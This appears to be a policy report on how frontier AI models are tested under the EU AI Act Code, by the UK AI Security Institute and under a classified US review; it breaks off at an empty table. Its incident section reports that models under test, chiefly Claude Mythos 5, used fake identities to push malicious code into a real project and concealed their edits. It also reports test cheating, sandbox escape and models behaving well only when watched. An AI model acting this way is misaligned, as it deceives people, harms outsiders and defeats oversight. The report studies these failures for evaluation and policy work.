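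This exemption lets evaluators reserve their time for models that can do something new, but it relies on benchmarks. The Code tells developers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors. That margin helps little once both models score near the maximum.

The second exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must first make "early search efforts", for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still finds nobody, it doesn't have to delay the release, but it must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the lack of an outside evaluation in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

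Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could keep a safe model off the market. But the developer, which wants to release the model, decides how much the extra uncertainty matters. A stricter rule could require the developer to limit access to the model until an evaluator became available.

Evaluators also have to be independent, which the Code defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It doesn't define when a fee becomes financial dependence. Presumably an evaluator could earn 2% of its income from one developer and still qualify, but not 80%. Active Site's 2025 trial would be a hard case, since an industry body that includes the tested companies paid for part of it.

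### Staff, computing and time

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must provide to the people who test its models, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. The Code suggests three ways for evaluators to show expertise: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Developers must give evaluators "adequate compute budgets", enough to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering help to fix software errors or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code gives no figures for the compute or engineering help and doesn't specify who pays the evaluators' salaries.

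The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is not a strict minimum, although *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a requirement. Still, a developer that allowed only five days would have to explain why the evaluators needed so much less.

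Developers have often allowed less than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had roughly three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, which was closer to the Code's figure but still short of it.

The AI Office should at least be able to see such shortcuts. The developer must send it a report on the model by the time of release, or an interim report if the Office allows a short delay. The report must describe what access and resources the evaluators had, unless the evaluators tell the Office directly. It must also include any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public may see much less, because developers must publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

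### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. For access to the model, Appendix 3.4 instead uses "adequate", which the Code doesn't define. The Code defines "appropriate" only in general terms, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three standards.

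| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send queries and read the replies and reasoning, with safeguards on or off | The model's standing instructions, its safeguards, the topics in its training data, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also retrain the model on new examples and see the probability of each possible next word | Also the model's settings and tools, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
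| 3 | Also examine and change the model's internal activity, and test its filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could plan an attack on a hospital's computer network. With level 1 access, they can ask it for a plan using many different prompts. If it produces one that works, they know it has the ability, and they can turn the filters back on to check whether customers could use it. But if it fails, they can't rule out the ability, because a better prompt might have succeeded. They also have little chance of finding a hidden phrase that switches on dangerous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues think this level may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

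Level 2 makes a failure more informative. Suppose the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the attack only 1% of the time. Evaluators who asked 100 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing the right answer, while an attacker could keep trying. Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities can measure that 1% directly, at least for short answers. They can also retrain the model on examples of similar attacks. If it still can't produce a plan, that is much stronger evidence than a refusal or a few bad answers that it lacks the ability.

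Evaluators with level 2 access still can't check the developer's own results, because they get descriptions of the tests but not the transcripts. They could also miss an ability that the model deliberately hides during testing. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. They argue that companies could offer it now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain.

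At level 3, evaluators can look for signs in the model's internal activity of knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. They can also read the transcripts to check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its tests. This level of access gives the best grounds for a decision about release, but it can't prove that no dangerous ability remains. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from models that anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried this kind of access on closed models. Level 3 access also carries the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, although evaluators could reduce that risk by working through a controlled interface or at the company's offices.

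The three levels would make it easier to compare what evaluators received, but whether they match the Code is debatable. Charnock and colleagues call level 1 the minimum the Code allows, yet the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and they equate the state of the art with level 2. Level 1 may therefore be too little for a new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues accept that best practice is not always enough to comply and that the Code is open to interpretation.

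Even with level 3 access, evaluators can't measure how much a model would help a person without running a human trial. Level 1 access is usually enough for a trial, since participants only need to talk to the model with its filters off. Above all, a trial needs more time with an unchanged model.

### Would the Code require an eight-week human trial?

The Code lists "human uplift studies" as an example method, along with benchmarks and red teaming. It therefore permits a trial like Active Site's but doesn't require one by name. A developer could comply with Appendix 3.5 by having outsiders run only automated tests and expert probing, if these are appropriate for the risk.

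The Code arguably requires human trials indirectly. If a randomised trial is the best available way to measure how much a model helps novices, a "state-of-the-art" evaluation of that risk should include one. But under the Code, effort should be proportionate to the risk, and developers don't have to repeat assessments that are still valid. A regulator would probably find it hard to insist on a new laboratory trial for every model. It would have a stronger case if a model were far more capable than any tested in a human trial, and the developer's argument for releasing it depended on novices being unable to use its advice.

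Time is the main practical obstacle. An eight-week trial takes 40 business days, twice the Code's example. Even if the researchers had a laboratory, trained staff and participants ready on the day the model was finished, and needed only four weeks to analyse the results, the study would take 12 weeks. A developer that had planned a four-week evaluation would have to delay the release by eight weeks. Active Site took six months to publish its results, so 12 weeks is optimistic.

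The developer can't solve this by stopping an eight-week trial after 20 days, because the Code requires it to allow the full time its chosen method takes. This gives developers a reason to choose quicker tests. They could start the trial earlier with an unfinished version of the model, as Anthropic did with its biologists, but would then need evidence that the final version was similar. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation.

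A very small trial would be quicker to organise but might not meet the Code's standards. Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", and the Code's examples of how to show this include large enough samples and measuring statistical power. A company that tested eight people with the model and eight with the internet would struggle to meet this standard if it claimed the result ruled out a modest gain from the model.

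Running the trial after release would be much easier. Signatories must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A 12-week trial that began on the day of release would produce results about 14 weeks before the first update was due. This would fit well with Righetti's proposal for two trials a year. But a company doesn't have to update its report if it will release a more capable model within a month, and frontier developers now replace their models so often that many updates may never be required. The company must still revise its report whenever it has reason to think that the model's risks are no longer acceptable, and a worrying trial result could be such a reason.

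The Code also helps outsiders who want to study a model after release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exemption applies. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms would give researchers more freedom than Active Site had in 2025, when its industry funder had a say in publication. But researchers would still need money for a laboratory and participants' wages.

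If a trial showed that a released model was too dangerous, the developer would have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. These measures would not work on copies that people had already downloaded. An eight-week trial before release is therefore easiest to justify for a very capable model whose weights the developer plans to publish, even though the Code does not set a longer testing period for such models.

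### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times the cost of Active Site's trial.

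When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can obtain far more access than the Code promises to outside evaluators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before completing a full investigation, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

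The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through ordinary public procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This test is more specific than the Code's definition, but it could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, who have worked for those companies. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to weigh independence against experience.

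It can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing and other matters.

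The Office has begun cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for the developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a company's practices with it, a "first tool of choice". This approach is reasonable while the rules are vague and untested in court. But companies will have little reason to give evaluators 20 days, or to pay for a human trial, unless they expect the Office to object when they don't.

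Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. A trial like Active Site's, with four full-time staff, would occupy a ninth of the unit for more than a year. The Office could hire outside experts for the laboratory work, but its own staff would still have to choose the task, supervise the contractors and interpret the results.

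The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The drafters also thought the Commission hired too slowly and paid too little to attract leading researchers. They urged the Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had no regulations to enforce, but it had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying more than government usually does and hiring them quickly.

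## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the Code's drafters urged the Commission to copy, has tested the most capable models for three years. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it can't make companies hand over their models. The Office can also fine companies, but it has few people to test models.

### A testing body with no powers to regulate

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. AISI is a directorate of the government's science department, so it answers to ministers. It calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

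By May 2024, six months after its founding, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and that October it described its safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for research on making AI systems behave as intended, from a £27 million fund that it shares with partners. An earlier scheme offered up to £200,000 per project, which would pay for only a small part of a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

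AISI's job is to tell the government what advanced models can do. It designs and runs tests, and has been working since 2024 on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. That seems unlikely to change soon. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help companies agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

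### Access by consent

AISI obtains unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026. In return, AISI's specialists look for weaknesses at no charge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens before release. Companies also trust AISI enough to let it switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for cyber attacks.

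This arrangement broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The reasons had little to do with AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1. In October the administration reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

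Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report on September 24 and the Telegraph's on October 11, so AISI probably went without Mythos 5.1 for longer. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release, and an evaluator that lost 17 of them would have had five left. An interruption could disrupt a human trial even more. If AISI were eight weeks into planning a trial and lost the model on the day the participants arrived, it would have to send them home or give them an older model.

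Britain could pass a law requiring companies to let AISI test any model they sell in the country, but it might not have helped in this case. Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so the law would not have covered it. If the model had been on sale in Britain, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and could have resolved them by leaving the British market until the Americans had finished.

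### What AISI tests and what it publishes

AISI tests whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks. It also tests whether models can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well safeguards work. Its research also covers effects on society, such as whether models can manipulate people's beliefs.

The AI Security Institute tries to start each test from a specific route to harm. Its staff work out what an attacker would have to do, which steps a model might make easier, and what result would show that it did. Being part of the state helps most here, because the details often depend on secret information about potential attackers. A private evaluator can ask biologists which steps are hard, but it usually can't find out what a particular group has already tried.

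AISI publishes much of its work on cyber attacks, including results for named models. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. It also found that recent models with downloadable weights trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also showed that evaluators who limit how much computing power a model may use can underestimate what the model can do, which casts doubt on some tests by other organisations.

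AISI publishes less about biology. The two biological posts on its blog in October 2026 were about AI tools for biologists, and neither reported how much a new chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Some of this secrecy is clearly sensible. When AISI finds a way around a company's safeguards, it can tell the company, and publishing the method before the problem is fixed would help attackers. But if AISI publishes nothing about a model's biological abilities, outsiders can't tell whether the model did badly, did well or was never tested.

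AISI also gives away Inspect, its program for building and running tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. This saves each of them from paying for the same engineering and makes it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's work, but nothing comparable exists yet for human trials.

### AISI's studies with people

Several of AISI's human studies are unrelated to weapons. In 2025 it published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people and, separately, a large study of people who used chatbots for political information. In early 2026 it described a pilot study of how much AI helps workers with common tasks. Studies like these do not need a laboratory, and researchers can measure a change of opinion directly, without a harmless stand-in for the real task.

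In AISI's most striking biology result, which Transformer reported, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. That could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would call for very different responses.

AISI runs human studies only in the last of its three tiers of testing, which can take several weeks, and doesn't try to run one for every model. It also uses human studies to interpret the cheaper tests. Suppose a study finds that a model scoring 60% on an automated test gives novices no measurable help, while a model scoring 80% helps them a lot. AISI can then run the automated test on each new model and look more closely at any that approaches 80%.

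AISI suggests that automated tests could also take prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and AI models, so that a new model has to answer the vague and mistaken questions that beginners ask. The records from Active Site's trial would suit this well. However, the recorded prompts are fixed, so if the new model asks a useful question or warns of a mistake, the next prompt may make no sense.

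### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for cyber tests. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber filters and given the models internet access, as it normally did, because a human attacker would have it too.

In ten of those attempts, models went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these figures:

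| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project that anyone could use. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

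Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would do this elsewhere, because the attempts were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A few of the nine attempts may therefore have involved such actions only because an earlier one had.

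On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped the tests within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. AISI has found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

### The model or the test?

AISI accepts some of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it never told the models to leave outsiders alone. It also set up some tasks incorrectly, so they appeared to the model to have no legitimate solution.

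AISI had published two warning signs before the incident. In April 2026, it reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the staff. On July 21, four days before the incident began, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Neither result showed that a model would try to deceive strangers, which AISI had never seen before. But the team knew its models routinely broke the rules, so it had good reason to supervise them more closely.

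The test's flaws don't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because it sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In October, AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, into how the model's failure to act as intended contributed to the incident.

For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar behaviour, though less of it, in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when a model has written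 that it believes nothing is real.

This advice seems right, because a model under test can nearly always find some reason to think it is being tested, and a model working for a customer may find one too. If evaluators dismissed every case in which the model mentioned a simulation, they would dismiss most of their evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's inquiry, called the behaviour concerning and acknowledged that it had affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better, but they disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested. If the newer models hold back only when they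 suspect they are being watched, their good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its work. It no longer gives models open internet access by default, and staff must justify each exception. New monitoring can block a model's actions during a test. AISI also checks that models can solve each task in the intended way, and designs its tests assuming that a capable model may try to go further than it should. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, supported this work.

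AISI has also searched for earlier cases. By the time of its first report, it had scanned around 40,000 old test records containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such searches can miss cases, as happened when Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records from its own cyber tests. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the scan had skipped some records.

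Those four cases also show that the danger isn't limited to government testers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner of Anthropic's. The partner told Claude in these tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. AISI's case is worse in one respect, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

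AISI deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its own mistakes within a week of discovering them. It also planned an independent review by METR, which is important because AISI was otherwise investigating itself. But the pause prevented the government body with the most experience of testing these models from running its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months, while companies continued to release new models. Tighter internet controls may also make future tests less realistic, and a model that fails in a restricted environment might succeed with the tools a real attacker would have.

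### Independent of companies, but not of ministers

AISI sells no models and takes no fees from the companies it tests, so it has much less reason than a developer or a paid evaluator to report favorable results. Its record is fairly good evidence that this arrangement works. It published the Mythos 5 findings while it still depended on Anthropic for access, and on September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

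Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the first of these reports. American policy is a much more likely explanation than retaliation, because the White House made the same request of OpenAI. Still, AISI's staff know that any company could withhold its next model, and outsiders can't see whether that affects the wording of AISI's reports.

Ministers are another source of pressure on AISI. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and the same people have worked on attracting investment and on testing models. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building AISI and for establishing zones across the country to attract AI development. There is no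 sign that her holding both roles softened any test result, and an adviser who understands the tests is useful to a Prime Minister. But if AISI found that a major investor's model was too dangerous to release, the person responsible for that finding should not also be responsible for the government's relations with the industry.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's private testing firms. AISI could help set the requirements for testing AI in essential services, for example, and the national accreditation body could then certify the firms that met them. This would give Britain more people who can test models and make AISI's work less dependent on decisions made in Washington. The drawback is that AISI would acquire a commercial interest. If the government expected it to help British testing firms grow, AISI would find it harder to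 say publicly that one of them had done poor work.

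## Classified testing by the United States government

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. It had just set up its own programme for reviewing them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models the programme covers. The tests and thresholds are classified. Three years earlier, the American and British approaches looked much more alike.

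### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain founded its own institute the same month. NIST writes technical standards and can't keep a product off the market, so the US institute depended on developers' consent, as Britain's does.

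Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute their major new models before and after release. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. The institute still published some results in late 2024, in joint reports with AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

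President Trump cancelled Biden's order on January 20, 2025. That June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test models under voluntary agreements and be the industry's main government contact for testing, but would focus on risks it could demonstrate, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons.

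The institute never had much money for human trials. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up, enough for about five trials like Active Site's if it spent the money on nothing else.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. They had to consult NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

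The review starts with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The agencies also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

The rest is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. The order says that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

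The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model could be very good at helping novices make a virus and still not be covered. Any government test of that ability would have to come under another arrangement, such as CAISI's agreements.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", as PYMNTS reported. His criticism may be partisan, but the NSA's expertise only partly answers it. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, but testing an AI model also requires people who can elicit the model's best performance.

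### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

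The government first let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to the models on July 1.

The decision was not based on any agreed test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "entirely arbitrary" and says it was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. If so, the new benchmark might not have helped. A benchmark of hacking ability can show that a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, but testing whether the safeguards work requires attacking them.

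On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But the government has withdrawn one company's models and decided when another could launch, and every developer now knows what may happen if it declines a "voluntary" request.

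The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, and Conner plainly distrusts President Trump. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion about the order.

Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be true of a formal permit system, but in June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law, which it had never used in this way before. Anthropic's customers lost access long before a court could have ruled.

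Conner's description fits June and July 2026 well. Whether it fits later models is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see whether the government has asked a developer to delay one. The arrangement is worse than licensing in one respect. An applicant for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. Under this arrangement, a president could favour a friendly company, or give one political party's contractors early access, without outsiders knowing.

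Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. This seems better than either a purely voluntary system or the present one, because a government that finds a serious danger needs to act within hours but can explain its decision afterwards.

### The fight over the framework

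On August 3 a White House official said the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not. Axios quoted the official as saying that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported.

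Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme.

The government sent 132 pages in mid-September. The commentator Gary Marcus, who received a copy, said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

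| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31, 2026 |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | May 24, 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 |

The messages on this list begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was approving partners before it had finished the rules. They continue for weeks afterwards, which suggests that the government was still helping to decide who got new models first.

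The government says releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It cites an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Someone may have classified the document since then, or parts of it may always have been secret. The government also relies on other exemptions, including one for internal deliberations, but that exemption suits a draft better than a finished framework that companies are already using.

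As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on these claims. A ruling may come too late to be of much use for the models already under review. Developers release new ones every few weeks or months, as Protect Democracy points out in its complaint.

### What needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. Its tasks may draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers or about unfixed flaws in American systems. Publishing them would give attackers a list of things worth trying with an AI model. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of the models' abilities.

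It is less clear whether the government should keep the exact threshold secret. If developers knew it, they could hold a model just below it to avoid review, but they need some idea of where it is to prepare safeguards in time. The government could publish a description in words, as OpenAI does for its "High" level, and keep the scoring secret.

The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how a developer applies for review, how long the government has to answer, or who hears a complaint. Protect Democracy says it is seeking only this kind of information and the participants' identities, not the benchmarks or thresholds. The government replies that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. It could also argue that releasing the names would help hackers decide which partners to steal a powerful model from. These are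 reasons to withhold the names, but they don't justify hiding the criteria for choosing the partners.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each published a detailed account on August 26. Protect Democracy argues that researchers now working on this problem can't know whether the government's review tests for it, so they may duplicate the government's work or miss something the government assumes they are covering.

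Classified testing also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In that proposal, Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch mistakes.

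The government could easily misjudge a model. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a new model scores 52%, so the government decides not to review it. A second team with better software around the same model might get 75%. GPT-4 Turbo once gained far more than that from better software. A developer might spot such an error if it could see the tests, but the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate".

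The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. Part of its job is breaking into foreign computer systems, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency could have a reason to limit access to such a model for as long as possible. No public evidence shows that this has affected a decision, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find. The companies' September 2026 pledge to use outside evaluators doesn't solve this problem, because it covers tests of their own models, not the government's decisions.

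Liu's remedy is to use federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would appoint them as outside assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

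The proposal solves several practical problems. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Few private evaluators can offer all of this. Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with the centres.

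The weakness is that the assessors would not be independent of the NSA, the subject of Liu's main complaint. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay them. The NSA also sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. Staff there may be willing to tell the NSA that a test is bad, but they would be criticising their own customer, as a paid evaluator does when it criticises a developer.

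Congress could reduce this problem by having another department choose the assessor, or by requiring the assessor to send its findings to the congressional intelligence committees, which can already see classified material. It would also help to separate checks of the benchmark from checks of individual models. The assessor could check the benchmark perhaps once or twice a year, without delaying any release. For individual models, it could rerun a sample of the tests, mainly for those that score near the threshold. With these changes the proposal would be well worth adopting, since even an imperfect outside check is better than none.

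### What fits into 30 days

Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the EU Code's example of 20. But the order allows "up to" 30 days, so the government may get fewer. The comparison below uses the timing of studies that evaluators have completed.

| Kind of test | Time it took | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
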